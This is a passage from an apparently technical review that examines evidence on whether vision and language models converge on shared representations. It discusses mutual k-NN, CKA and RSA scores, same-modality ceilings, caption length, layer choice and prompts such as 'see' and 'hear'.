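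Models from the same family are an easy comparison because they have similar designs and training. DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, which were trained differently, scored lower than the same-family pairs, but their score also fell much less than the cross-modal scores.

*From Plato to Aristotle* tested more varied pairs on COCO, a collection of everyday photos with captions. Its galleries ranged from 256 to 16,384 images, with $k=10$. For each pair of models, the team fitted a line to the logarithm of the score against the logarithm of the gallery size. A slope of 0 means the score does not change with gallery size, and −1 means it halves whenever the gallery doubles.

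| Pairs of models | Median slope | Score left after the gallery doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M language models that differ only in random seed (4 pairs) | −0.01 | 99% |
| Vision models with different training (10 pairs) | −0.21 | 86% |
| A vision model and a language model (15 pairs) | −0.57 | 67% |
| Chance level | −1.00 | 50% |

Agreement declined in all ten pairs of vision models, so differences in training can reduce fine-grained agreement even when both models see the same photos. Agreement across modalities fell much more steeply, from a median of 0.091 in the smallest gallery to 0.0085 in the largest.

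However, the slopes are related to the scores, so they are not entirely separate evidence. A pair of identical models has a slope of 0 and a pair of unrelated models has a slope of about −1, so pairs with low scores tend to have steep slopes. The three groups rank in the same order by slope as by score.

### Is the fall just the effect of a stricter test?

A defender of convergence can answer that a fixed $k$ on a growing gallery is an ever stricter test, so lower scores are to be expected. *From Plato to Aristotle* develops this answer. Two models disagree about an item's neighbours when one of them moves items across the boundary between the ten nearest and the rest. When few neighbours change, a heuristic derivation gives

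$$1-S\approx\frac{d}{2}\,\sigma(\rho),\qquad \rho\propto\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{1/d}$$

Here $\rho$ is the radius of the neighbourhood, $d$ is the number of dimensions along which the items vary, and $\sigma(\rho)$ is the typical disagreement about distances near that radius, as a fraction of the radius. A disagreement of 0.05 is 5 percent of a radius of 1 but 10 percent of a radius of 0.5. Neighbourhoods are smaller in a denser gallery, so the same disagreement displaces more neighbours.

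The paper conjectures that, as the gallery grows without limit and $k$ stays fixed, the score's limit depends on the pair of models. The score would approach 1 if the models agree on small neighbourhoods up to a local change of scale. It would settle somewhere between 0 and 1 if both arrangements are smooth but stretch some directions differently. It would approach 0 only if one model keeps apart items that the other places arbitrarily close together. Models with the same fine structure would pass the test at any density, so the test's strictness explains the fall in the score only if the models also disagree at short distances.

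The COCO results support the idea that $k/n$ sets the level of detail. At the same ratio, median scores for $k=100$ were within 4 percent of those for $k=10$, while those for $k=1$ differed by up to 19 percent. Some of this stability is trivial, because with $k=100$ and 256 images the vision-language pairs scored only 1.10 times chance. The team also planned to predict scores at new gallery sizes from the crossings at the boundary, but dropped that test because every candidate method failed a preliminary check.

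### Twelve thousand times chance

The defender can also point out that the scores remain far above chance. Dividing $k$ by $n$ gives the chance level, and the scores of Koepke and colleagues then give these ratios:

| Gallery | $k$ | Share of the gallery | Score | Score divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10 | 1% | 0.135 | 14 |
| 15 million | 10 | 0.00007% | 0.008 | 12,000 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.058 | 59 |
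| 15 million | 1 | 0.000007% | 0.001 | 15,000 |

The paper reports a ratio of about 800 for the 15 million items. That is 0.008 divided by 0.00001, the chance level for a gallery of one million, so the authors probably used the wrong gallery size.

Koepke and colleagues do not think the ratio matters, because identical representations would share their neighbours at every level of detail, and an overlap of about 1 percent is very far from that. This is a good reply to the claim that the models have already converged.

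The ratio does matter for their other claim, that the shared structure is coarse. Suppose two models share 13.5 percent of each item's nearest 150,000 neighbours but have no finer structure in common. Each of an item's ten nearest neighbours in one model would then have a probability of $0.135\times10/150{,}000$, or 0.000009, of being among its ten nearest in the other. The observed score of 0.008 is about 900 times higher. Two models that grouped items identically but ordered them at random within each group would score 0.008 if each group had about 1,250 members, a narrow category in a gallery of 15 million.

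Leftover copies could explain much of this. Koepke and colleagues report that the matches in the two large galleries are mostly near-duplicates that their fingerprints missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently. With only about 80 shared neighbours at 15 million items, a few dozen copies would make up a large part of the score.

The same calculation gives a more modest result for COCO. Ten neighbours are 3.9 percent of 256 images, and the median score at that size was 0.091. If the models agreed on nothing finer than that, the score among 16,384 images would be about 0.0014, but the actual median was six times as high. The models therefore do agree on some finer structure, but the ratio of 12,000 exaggerates how much.

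### The capability trend and the meaning of "local"

On WIT-1024, language models that predict text better share more neighbours with DINOv2. Koepke and colleagues found that this trend disappeared with $k=10$ in the million-item gallery, as the differences between language models narrowed. With $k=10{,}000$, the trend returned and largely matched the original.

The first version of the paper, from April 2026, reported results for large galleries at $k=1$ and $k=10$ and said that the trend "largely vanishes" at a million items. The results at $k=n/100$ in the current version show that better language models still agree more with DINOv2 in a large gallery, provided the neighbourhoods are as broad as they were in 2024.

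The disappearance of the trend at $k=10$ is harder to interpret. If all scores fell by a factor of ten, a model that shared twice as many neighbours as another would still share twice as many, but the gap between their scores would be a tenth as wide. Scores based on few matches are also noisier. A rank correlation between ability and score would show whether the trend is gone or has only become too small to see.

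Koepke and colleagues use these results to argue that the "local" agreement Gröger and colleagues found after calibration is coarse. Gröger and colleagues used values of $k$ from 10 to 100 on about a thousand items, so each neighbourhood covered 1 to 10 percent of the gallery, a range that Koepke and colleagues consider entirely coarse.

Calibration cannot settle this because it removes chance similarity but does not change the level of detail. Correcting for chance changes Koepke and colleagues' scores by at most 0.009 with 1,024 items, and by less than 0.0001 with 100,000 or more.

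Their reinterpretation does not explain why calibration affected the trends in mutual k-NN and CKA so differently if both measure the same coarse overlap. How calibration interacts with the layer search could be the reason, as *From Plato to Aristotle* argues, but neighbourhood size is not. The criticism therefore applies more strongly to the word "local" than to the trend itself, which the test with 10,000 neighbours confirmed in a gallery a thousand times larger.

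Some researchers sympathetic to the Platonic hypothesis also describe the shared structure as coarse. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), including Phillip Isola, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, match a set of images to a set of captions without using any known pairs. Because they expect agreement to be mainly coarse, they first divide each set into 30 clusters and match the clusters instead of single items. On COCO, an average of 15 percent of the candidates end up closer to an item than its true partner does, compared with 50 percent for random matching and 0.06 percent for CLIP. This error includes any mistakes made in the blind search, so the models may share more detail than the method recovers.

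### A test at matched granularity

To separate the readings, researchers would need to measure the capability trend at several values of $k/n$, as *From Plato to Aristotle* proposes. In a gallery of a million items, values of $k$ from 10 to 10,000 would cover ratios from 0.001 percent to 1 percent. Researchers would also need to test pairs of models within one modality at the same settings and remove near-duplicates from the gallery more strictly.

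The evidence would favour Koepke and colleagues if better language models showed higher agreement at a neighbourhood size of 1 percent but no increase at 0.01 or 0.001 percent, even relative to their low scores there. It would favour Huh and colleagues if agreement rose at every size and the gap to the same-modality pairs narrowed. If the rise faded out at an intermediate size, that would be the neighbourhood size that the Aristotelian hypothesis leaves unspecified.

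## Whether a score of 0.16 is high or low

Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between their best score, 0.16, and the maximum of 1 was noise or a real difference. The answer depends on what one compares the score with.

### Three yardsticks

A score's statistical significance, its ratio to the chance level, and its closeness to 1 measure different things. Significance is the easiest to achieve, and it shows only that the models are related in some way.

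The ratio to chance can be huge in a large gallery even if the models disagree about nearly every neighbour, but its maximum is low in a small gallery. Two identical models would score only 102 times chance among 1,024 items, and the best pair of 2024 scored 16 times chance.

The claim that models approach a single representation depends on how close their scores are to 1. But even two vision models given the same photos score below 1 with each other. A more realistic standard is the same-modality ceiling, the score that two good models of one modality reach with each other.

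*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) measured such ceilings on WIT-1024 and also scored three models trained on matched images and captions.

| Models compared on WIT-1024 | Mutual k-NN, $k=10$ |
|---|---|
| Any two models, with shuffled captions | 0.01 |
| SigLIP 2, image side and text side (trained on pairs) | 0.079 |
| DINOv3 (vision) and Qwen3-8B (language) | 0.143 |
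| Best score of 2024 | 0.16 |
| CLIP, image side and text side (trained on pairs) | 0.199 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, image side and text side (trained on pairs) | 0.224 |
| Qwen3-8B and NV-Embed-v2 (both language) | about 0.5 |
| Two vision models | 0.538 |

A score of 0.16 is low compared with the ceilings, at less than a third of what two models of one modality reach, but it is respectable compared with CLIP's score. CLIP is very good at picking out the right caption for a photo, yet its image and text encoders share only two neighbours in ten on this dataset. A low score therefore doesn't show that two representations are hard to match. The Wikipedia captions also lower CLIP's score, which is 0.317 on the everyday photos of COCO.

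The ceilings help estimate how much noise lowers the score. Suppose every item had one true set of ten neighbours, and each model found some of them and filled the other places at random. If one model finds a share $a$ of the true neighbours, the other finds a share $b$, and their errors are independent, their lists overlap by about $ab$. Two equally good vision models that score 0.538 with each other would each find $\sqrt{0.538}\approx0.73$ of the true neighbours, and two equally good language models that score 0.5 would each find 0.71. A vision model and a language model should then score about $0.73\times0.71\approx0.52$.

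They actually score 0.143, so independent errors around one common arrangement cannot explain the gap. The cause must be something that models of one modality share and models of the other lack. It could be the content of the photos and captions, or the way each kind of model arranges that content.

### Same-modality ceilings on ImageNet

Koepke and colleagues argue for the second explanation. They had Google's Gemini model write captions of several lengths for each photo in the ImageNet validation set, which has 1,000 labelled classes. They then compared DINOv2-base with 12 language models and corrected every score for chance and for the layer search.

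RSA was about 0.95 between vision models from the same family and about 0.82 between DINOv2 and DINOv3. Six language models, some from different families, agreed at 0.94 to 0.98 on the order of distances within each class. Agreement across modalities reached 83 to 92 percent of the vision ceiling in CKA but only 51 to 58 percent in RSA.

These percentages depend on the choice of ceiling. For DINOv2 and the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, the team reports an RSA of 0.55, which is 58 percent of the 0.95 ceiling but 67 percent of the 0.82 ceiling. The 0.82 ceiling seems fairer, because a vision model and a language model never have the same training recipe. Even 0.82 may be too high, since DINOv3 is the direct successor of DINOv2 and learns in a similar way.

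The ceiling for mutual k-NN also varies with the test images. With one ImageNet photo per class, pairs of vision models scored between 0.48 and 0.68. With twenty per class, they scored between 0.73 and 0.82, because a photo's nearest neighbours in every model could then all come from its own class.

### Why CKA comes closer to the ceiling than RSA

The two measures give different weight to the directions along which a model's vectors vary. Koepke and colleagues write CKA as a sum over pairs of directions, one from each model:

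$$\mathrm{CKA}=\sum_{i,j}\hat\lambda_i^X\,\hat\lambda_j^Y\,(u_i^X\cdot u_j^Y)^2$$

Here $u_i^X$ gives each item's position along the $i$-th main direction of model $X$, and $\hat\lambda_i^X$ is the variance along that direction, divided by the square root of the sum of the squared variances. Because CKA multiplies the two models' variances, high-variance directions count far more than low-variance ones. Suppose both models have three directions with variances 4, 2 and 1, and they agree perfectly on the first two and not at all on the third. Their CKA is $(16+4)/21\approx0.95$, although the third direction accounts for a seventh of each model's variance.

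RSA with ranks counts every comparison between two distances equally. Many of those distances are nearly the same, so directions that contribute little to them determine which one is longer.

To find where the modalities agree, the team rebuilt each model's vectors from only its $j$ largest directions and computed RSA between the two reduced versions for increasing values of $j$. For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, on 5,000 photos with 500-word captions, RSA peaked at 0.75 with three directions and fell to 0.55 with all of them. The three directions accounted for only 27 and 31 percent of the two models' variance but 80 percent of the weight in CKA, which fell by just 0.01 from its peak. The pattern was similar across all twelve language models, with RSA falling by 0.10 to 0.25 on individual photos.

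Koepke and colleagues give two arguments that the smaller directions are not noise. The stronger one compares models of the same modality. As directions were added, RSA fell from its peak by only 0.02 between two vision models and by only 0.003 between two language models. If the smaller directions held independent noise, those scores would have fallen further. The other argument is that each reduced model agrees better with its own complete version as directions are added. This doesn't rule out noise, because the agreement must reach 1 once every direction is back, even if the last ones contain only noise.

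The models share some structure beyond the three directions at which RSA peaks. Herbst and colleagues compressed the vectors in a similar way and found that mutual k-NN on WIT-1024 collapsed when they kept fewer than about 100 of the thousands of directions in a language model. But when RSA compares all pairs, the structure that the models do not share outweighs the shared structure in the smaller directions.

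A high CKA score also requires very little agreement on detail, as Weng, Martin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing*. They gave every COCO image the caption of a different but similar image. A skiing photo, for example, might get the caption of another skiing photo. Two annotators independently checked a sample, and each judged about 61 percent of the new captions wrong. CKA between DINOv2 and a text encoder was still 0.66. When the team instead kept 80 percent of the true pairs and shuffled the rest at random, CKA was only 0.46.

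Weng and colleagues explain this by proving that CKA is, up to a constant factor, an average over all pairs of items. Each pair's contribution depends on how similarly the two models represent the difference between its items. Among the captions, pairs of near neighbours made up 1.7 percent of all pairs and contributed 0.26 percent of the score. Two models can therefore reach 83 to 92 percent of the CKA ceiling even if they represent the differences between similar items very differently.

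Neighbour scores have the same weakness. The team tested 22 models trained to match images with captions. They used 50 neighbours among the 5,000 COCO validation images, or 1 percent of the gallery, the same proportion as in 2024. After subtracting chance, swapping the captions removed only about a quarter of the neighbour agreement, but the models' success at ranking an image's assigned caption first fell to about a tenth of its original level. Much of a score like 0.16 could therefore come from agreement about the kind of scene.

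### Is the gap largest in fine detail?

Koepke and colleagues conclude that the gap between modalities is largest where the structure is most fine-grained. Their RSA figures do not bear this out:

| Distances compared | Cross-modal RSA as a share of the vision ceiling |
|---|---|
| Between the average vectors of classes | 84% (0.79 against 0.94) |
| Between photos of the same class | 77–85% |
| Between all photos | 51–58% |

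Distances between photos of one class, such as a single breed of dog, require the finest distinctions of the three, yet the models come about as close to the ceiling there as they do for class averages. They fall furthest below it when all photos are compared. With 15 photos in each of 1,000 classes, fewer than one pair in a thousand comes from the same class, so that score mostly reflects distances between unlike things. One such comparison is whether a particular spaniel is closer to a particular church or to a particular canoe. The background and pose in each photo affect these distances, and averaging over a class removes most of that effect.

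The percentages are compatible with the team's conclusion. If two vision models agree less within classes than overall, 80 percent of that lower agreement could be a modest score. The team also searched for the best layers separately for the within-class measure, so the rows may describe different layers.

Models share far fewer neighbours in dense galleries, which is stronger evidence that they disagree on detail. But *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision and language models share "subtle distinctions aligned with human judgments". The ImageNet figures support the narrower claim that the models agree better on the average photo of a class than on how individual photos relate to everything else.

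### Longer captions

A caption leaves out most of what a photo shows, which could explain the gap even if the representations are organised in the same way. Huh and colleagues' 2024 finding that alignment rises with caption length fits this explanation. They used a language model, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, to summarise the long captions in the Densely Captioned Images dataset to several lengths.

Herbst and colleagues ran a similar test on DOCCI, a collection of photos with long captions written by people. They asked Qwen3-8B to shorten the captions to between 10 and 75 percent of their length. Shorter captions lowered the scores but hardly changed the ranking of the model pairs. In the one example the paper prints, the caption was shortened less than its label indicates. The original describes a teddy bear in about 177 words, and the "10 percent" version still has 35 words and mentions the bear's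 hat, bow, paddle and cube game.

Length is also an imperfect measure of information. *Time Series, Vision, and Language* (2026) replaces it with surprisal, which is high for words that a language model finds hard to predict. For a caption of words $w_1,\dots,w_T$, the total is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

with the probabilities taken from GPT-2. A long caption full of predictable phrases then counts for less than an equally long one with unexpected details. But surprisal doesn't distinguish visual details from other surprising content. An unusual surname would raise the total without describing the photo.

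Koepke and colleagues tested a much wider range of caption lengths, from a single sentence of under 15 words to descriptions of more than 1,000. On ImageNet, agreement between vision and language models stopped rising at 100 to 250 words. On WIT-1024, RSA rose from 0.48 to 0.64 and CKA from 0.66 to 0.82, and both had levelled off by about 250 words. RSA between language models was 0.92 to 0.99 at every length, so the longer captions closed about a third of the gap to that level.

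The original Wikipedia captions gave lower scores than any of the Gemini captions. They even lowered the agreement between two language models from different families to 0.75. Part of the shortfall in the 0.16 score therefore comes from short, uninformative captions, and better captions remove that part.

### Missing information or different organisation

Koepke and colleagues call the gap that remains after 250 words organisational, since more words would otherwise have kept closing it.

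The plateau has other possible causes. A single model wrote every caption, so anything it overlooks or cannot describe is likely to be missing at every length. The language models' vectors are also averages over all the tokens in a caption, so a detail in one sentence affects the vector less in a 1,000-word caption than in a 100-word one, and may be lost even though it is in the text.

The high ceilings also do not rule out missing information as a reason for low agreement between vision and language models. Two vision models given the same photo both have access to everything the caption leaves out, and two language models given the same caption both have access to its exact wording, which has no counterpart in the photo. Agreement would therefore be high within each modality and low between them, even if the models organised all the information they had in common in the same way.

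*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) provides evidence on the effect of wording. The researchers trained small text encoders of the same size on the captions of 29,000 Flickr photos, five per photo. One encoder learned to give different captions of the same photo similar vectors, while another learned to predict the next token. On 1,000 test pairs, the first encoder scored 0.062 in mutual k-NN with a separately trained image encoder, and the second scored 0.042. Training the second encoder on pairs of captions of the same photo raised its score only to 0.043.

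The team also estimated what fraction $\rho$ of a text encoder's vector depends on the scene and not on the wording of one caption. They prove that, after the best possible rotation, the average squared distance between text and image vectors is at least

$$2k(1-\rho)$$

for vectors with $k$ uncorrelated entries of equal variance. With $k=32$, unrelated vectors would be 64 apart. The next-token encoder had a $\rho$ of 0.608, which puts the distance at 25.1 or more, and its measured distance from DINOv2 was 40.3. For the other encoder, $\rho$ was 0.804, the lower limit 12.6 and the measured distance 33.5. Wording could thus account for more than half of the next-token encoder's distance from DINOv2. These are small models, however, and large language models may depend less on wording.

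Organisation also matters on the standard test. On WIT-1024, a 109-million-parameter text encoder trained in the first way scored 0.184 with DINOv2, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times larger. Both models received the same test captions, so the captions contained enough information for a score of at least 0.184. The smaller model's training data did help it, by showing which texts described the same image, and an image-captioning model had written many of those texts. The gain of 0.03 also leaves most of the gap to the ceiling of about 0.5 unexplained.

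The class averages on ImageNet are some evidence that the representations really are organised differently. Averaging over many photos and captions should remove most of the effect of details that any one caption happens to omit, yet agreement was still 0.79 against a ceiling of 0.94. Averaging does not correct for properties that captions nearly always leave out, such as fine texture.

The evidence shows that both causes contribute, but not how much each does. To set a fairer ceiling, researchers could give two language models captions of the same photo written by different people, and give two vision models different photos of the same scene. If agreement within each modality then fell close to the cross-modal level, shared wording and shared pixels would explain much of why the present ceilings are so high. If agreement stayed high, the case that vision and language models organise information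 differently would be much stronger.

A more direct test would train a flexible network to predict a photo's DINOv2 vector from its caption, then check on new photos whether the predicted vectors have the right neighbours. If they did, that would show that the captions contain the information and the language model arranges it differently. A failure would be less conclusive because the network might need more training data, but missing information would be the more likely cause if longer captions and more data both stopped helping.

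## Choosing layers, pooling tokens and wording prompts

A language model with 32 layers produces 640 vectors for a 20-token caption, one for every token at every layer. To find the caption's nearest neighbours, researchers first have to choose a layer and pool its 20 vectors into one, usually by keeping only the last token's vector or averaging all 20.

In a model that processes text from left to right, a token's vector can reflect only that token and the ones before it, so averaging the token vectors mixes vectors that cover different amounts of the caption. The last token's vector can reflect the whole caption, but the model uses it mainly to predict the next word, which may have little to do with what the caption describes.

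The choice can change which captions count as neighbours. Suppose each caption has two tokens and each token's vector has two numbers, the first high for dogs and the second high for beaches:

| Caption | First token | Last token | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "spaniel, beach" | (6, 0) | (0, 2) | (3, 1) |
| "retriever, sofa" | (6, 0) | (0, 0) | (3, 0) |
| "empty, beach" | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |

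The spaniel caption is closest to the empty beach caption when each caption is represented by its last token (distance 0, against 2 for the retriever), but closest to the retriever caption when each is represented by the mean of its tokens (distance 1, against 3 for the empty beach). If a vision model places the spaniel photo closest to the retriever photo, this item scores 0 with last-token pooling and 1 with mean pooling at $k=1$. Switching layers can also change the score, because each layer has its own vectors.

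Huh and colleagues used the mean, and took the idea of searching all layer pairs from Brain-Score, a benchmark that compares models with brain recordings. In their colour experiment, however, they put each colour word into three short sentences for the language model RoBERTa, averaged over tokens, and joined the last four layers without a search.

### Where in the network alignment peaks

Herbst and colleagues mapped alignment scores for every pair of layers on WIT-1024. The highest score for DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B, 0.143, came from layer 21 of 24 in the vision model and layer 30 of 36 in the language model. Alignment across modalities appeared mainly in later layers, but the final layers never gave the highest score and sometimes fell far short of it.

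Pairs of models of the same modality show different patterns. Two vision models matched in three broad blocks of layers at corresponding depths. Scores were above 0.3 in all three blocks and peaked in the later layers. Pairs of text-generating language models also often matched best in later layers. But Qwen3-8B and NV-Embed-v2, a model built to produce text embeddings, matched best in early to middle layers, perhaps because their later layers serve different purposes.

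*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* also places the peak in the middle to late layers, using a different measure. The researchers fitted a linear map from one model's vectors to the other's and correlated its predictions with the actual values on held-out items. Even early language layers predicted late vision layers fairly well, but early vision layers did not predict any language layer well.

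The researchers conclude that language models move away from surface form faster than vision models do. A simpler explanation may be that a caption already names what is in the photo. Averaging the vectors of an early language layer gives something close to a list of the caption's words, and words like "dog" and "beach" help predict a late vision layer, whereas an early vision layer represents only edges and textures.

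Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) report a result that seems to contradict the late peak. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, they studied Gemma 3, which accepts both text and images. They took the model's vector for a concept such as "Jupiter" at a given layer and optimised an image until its vector at that layer pointed the same way. For concepts such as animals, activities and seasons, more than half of the images optimised at layer 1 showed recognisable features of the target.

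But layer 1 here is the first layer of the language part. By then, the image has already passed through a vision encoder and an adapter, which converts the encoder's output into vectors that the language part can use. We would expect early alignment from this design, and it isn't evidence of where separately trained models align.

### Fixing the layer in advance

Searching for the best layer pair inflates scores for the reasons given earlier. Fixing the layers in advance avoids this, but a fixed layer can miss most of the alignment. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, used the final layer for most of their measurements. When they averaged each caption's representation over its tokens, Qwen3-14B and DINOv2 shared 0.078 of their ten nearest neighbours on WIT-1024. The smaller Qwen3-8B reached 0.143 with DINOv3 at the best layers,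 although the change of vision model may explain some of the gap.

In models trained on matched images and captions, agreement is almost as high at the final shared layer as at the best layer pair. Herbst and colleagues compared the two for CLIP, SigLIP 2 and Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B on three datasets. The largest difference was 0.016, and all the others were at most 0.006. These models are trained to maximise agreement at the final layer, whereas the training of a separate language model does not favour agreement with images at any particular depth. Comparing both kinds of model at the final layer would therefore put the separately trained ones at a disadvantage.

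In their tests of caption length on ImageNet, Koepke and colleagues compromised by searching for the best layers on a sample with 5 photos per class and computing the reported score on a sample with 15 per class. If the samples do not overlap, a layer pair that scored best in the search by luck has no advantage in the second sample.

A third option is to average the vectors of all layers, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. An earlier paper by Wang, Isola and Cheung found that the average often aligned better with vision and audio models than any single layer did. Their 2026 paper found it about as good as the best single layer. The two papers use different metrics, which could explain the difference.

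### Prompts to "see" or "hear"

In the earlier paper, *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) ask whether the wording of a prompt can change alignment while the model stays the same. They used six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, all trained only on text. They compared these with DINOv2 for images and with BEATs, a model trained on sounds without captions, for audio. The image data were WIT-1024 and 1,024 items from Densely Captioned Images. The audio data were 975 captioned clips each from AudioCaps and Clotho.

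Each measurement took four steps:

1. Place the caption in a prompt to imagine what it would look like to see the scene, a prompt to imagine what it would sound like to hear it, or a neutral prompt that names neither sense.
2. Let the model write a continuation, usually of 128 tokens.
3. Average the vectors over the generated tokens and over all layers.
4. Compute mutual k-NN between these averages and the vectors of the image or sound model.

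Generating text under the neutral prompt gave higher alignment than processing the caption alone. For Qwen3-32B, the "see" prompt raised alignment with DINOv2 further and lowered alignment with BEATs, while the "hear" prompt did the reverse. The paper shows the sizes of these gains only in plots.

For example, changing the prompt changed the neighbours of the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya", the name of a dish of fried rice wrapped in an omelette. Under the neutral prompt, the model generated text about where the dish is popular, and the caption's neighbours included a Thai dish, a Sri Lankan lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. Under the "see" prompt, it generated text about rice, omelette, sauce and toppings, and the neighbours included filled pancakes and spaghetti with pulled pork. The neighbours under the "see" prompt better matched DINOv2's neighbours for the photo.

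The "see" prompt can also make results worse. "MOLA map of Suess" is a caption for a height map of Mars. With the neutral prompt, the model's output correctly referred to the Mars orbiter's laser altimeter, but with the "see" prompt it contained speculation about Narnia and Dr. Seuss, and the caption's new neighbours had little to do with Mars.

Alignment also depended on the length of the generated text. With 32 or 64 tokens, the model often did little more than restate the task. Alignment rose up to 256 tokens and could fall again at 512, as the text drifted off topic. At 256 tokens, the "see" and "hear" prompts both produced higher alignment than the neutral prompt with both DINOv2 and BEATs, so the clear opposition between them at 128 tokens does not hold at every length.

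Alignment with sound models was weaker overall. Wang and colleagues suggest that BEATs learns low-level properties such as rhythm and timbre, which captions rarely describe. A version of BEATs trained further on sound labels aligned much better, which supports this explanation. In language models of most sizes, the vectors from the neutral prompt were closer to those from the "see" prompt than to those from the "hear" prompt, even for captions of sounds.

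When the team varied the wording, the overall pattern held for ten verbs, and "describe" could give higher alignment than "imagine". Turning the instruction into a statement ("they imagined seeing...") gave much lower alignment, so the effect depends on the model following an instruction, not just on the word "see". The team also tried null prompts, which put a random sentence from another image's caption before the text. These control for the extra words, but they are not a neutral baseline, because an unrelated visual description could also pull the vector away from the right neighbours.

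Larger models aligned better under the matching prompt, and their "see" and "hear" vectors were easier to tell apart. The team measured this separation along the line connecting the two groups' averages. On WIT-1024, the chance that a random "see" vector lay farther toward the "see" end than a random "hear" vector rose from 92 percent in the 4-billion-parameter model to 97 percent in the largest. Some separation is guaranteed because the line was computed from the same vectors it was used to separate, and wider layers make separation easier.

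The "see" prompt had a small practical benefit. Qwen3-14B answered yes-or-no questions about images using only their captions, and the prompt raised its score from 64.78 to 67.14 over 2,334 questions. One question asked whether a winter scene with skaters existed as a painting. The model answered no under the neutral prompt because the caption didn't mention a painting. With the "see" prompt, it referred to the Dutch painter Hendrick Avercamp and correctly answered yes.

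### Which generated tokens carry the alignment

*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle* examines the generated text token by token. Its main tests used Qwen3-14B with the "see" prompt, 128 generated tokens and the final layer, and measured alignment with DINOv2 using debiased CKA. Averaging over the generated tokens gave a score of 0.410, compared with 0.184 for averaging over the prompt's tokens.

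No single generated token did as well as the average of all of them:

| Way of pooling the generated tokens | Debiased CKA | Mutual k-NN |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.411 | 0.154 |
| Largest value of each neuron | 0.351 | 0.124 |
| Mean weighted by the model's attention | 0.293 | 0.098 |
| Best single token | 0.291 | 0.091 |

The last token was a particularly poor choice. In a separate test that also counted shared neighbours among the top ten, the last generated token scored 0.029, compared with 0.121 for the average over generated tokens. The last caption token scored 0.062, compared with 0.078 for the caption average. As described, this test should have reproduced the 0.154 in the table. Random runs of the model varied by only about 0.002, too little to explain the gap, so the two analyses must differ in some other step.

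Alignment consistently rose as the model's text turned to the subject of the caption. The model usually began with a generic preamble ("Okay, the user wants..."), repeated the prompt, recalled facts and then described the scene.

The "middle" in the title refers to mixtures, not to the middle of the text. The team averaged the first, middle and final thirds of each continuation separately, then mixed the three averages in 210 proportions. Mixtures of all three aligned better than any third alone. Mixing three independent continuations of the same prompt also improved alignment, but averaging the prompt's own tokens did no better than using one of its last tokens.

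Wang and colleagues conclude that different tokens carry complementary information. To rule out the possibility that the gain came merely from averaging, they added random noise to the averaged vectors. The noise lowered alignment for matched photos and captions but not for shuffled pairs. This test shows that averaging does not raise the score of unrelated data, but it does not rule out ordinary noise reduction. If every token carried the same content plus its own random error, averaging would still help matched pairs and leave shuffled pairs at zero, as the team observed.

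Captions of three different regions of one image provide better evidence for complementary content. Their continuations described different things, and blending the continuations gave higher alignment than any one alone.

The prompt's tokens aligned best at intermediate layers, as in earlier work on text embeddings, while generated tokens aligned best at late layers. The team does not settle on a reason. One possible reason is that the final layer mainly encodes the next word. At the end of a caption, that word carries little information about the scene, but while the model is writing a description, the next words are about the scene, so an average over 128 tokens would roughly summarise the description.

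### The preference for debiased CKA

Wang and colleagues' 2026 paper departs from mutual k-NN, which two of its three researchers had helped introduce in 2024. They explain that the measure is noisy on small datasets and that its result depends on the choice of $k$. They also tested the model on 500 mathematics problems and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, comparing its vectors with those of the written solutions. With 198 items and ten neighbours, unrelated representations would score about 0.05 on mutual k-NN.

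They rejected ordinary CKA because it rose when they added noise, even with shuffled pairs, as its dependence on effective dimension would predict.

These reasons are good for the small datasets but weaker for WIT-1024, where mutual k-NN fluctuates little. The main patterns also appeared with mutual k-NN. Switching to debiased CKA makes the result look larger than it is, because a debiased CKA score of 0.410 is not comparable with the 0.16 reported in 2024. The same vectors score 0.154 in mutual k-NN, about as high as the best layer pairs reach without any generated text.

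### Scores belong to a model in a context

Qwen3-14B's alignment with DINOv2, measured by debiased CKA, more than doubles when the language model describes the scene first instead of only processing the caption, even though its weights are the same. An alignment score therefore describes a model together with its prompt, the text it has generated, the layer and the pooling rule. Wang and colleagues argued in 2025 that the 2024 scores underestimate how similar language models are to vision models, because those scores come from captions alone.

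Under a sensory prompt, a larger model may align better because it follows instructions more reliably or can write down more facts, even if its representations of plain captions are arranged the same way as a smaller model's. Same-modality ceilings measured on plain captions are also no longer a fair benchmark, because generated text could raise or lower the agreement between two language models.

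Trying many prompts and reporting the best one carries the same risk of inflated results as searching over layers. To account for this, the shuffled comparison would have to repeat the whole search over prompts. "Describe" beat "imagine" in some tests, so the choice of prompt can affect the result.

### Existing structure or added description

The 2025 experiments suggest that a prompt improves alignment by adding descriptive text that makes the captions easier to match with photos, rather than by bringing out an arrangement that the model's vectors already contain. When the model generated no text, a sensory cue lowered alignment compared with no cue. Alignment improved only when the model generated new words to include in the average.

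Three further tests by Wang and colleagues show that the content of those words matters:

- **Random visual words.** Adding ten random visual attributes to each caption lowered alignment, so visual vocabulary alone does not help.
- **Switching the sense.** Rewriting a "see" continuation as a description of sounds moved alignment from the vision model toward the sound model, and the opposite rewrite did the reverse.
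- **Removing sensory words.** Rewriting the continuations in neutral language lowered alignment with both encoders.

The last test does not isolate the effect of sensory language as well as it seems to. The rewrite was supposed to remove only the sensory language and keep the events, but in the paper's baseball example it also replaced the batter, catcher and umpire of the "see" continuation with "three individuals" waiting for "an action". Losing those nouns could lower alignment even if removing the sensory language had no effect.

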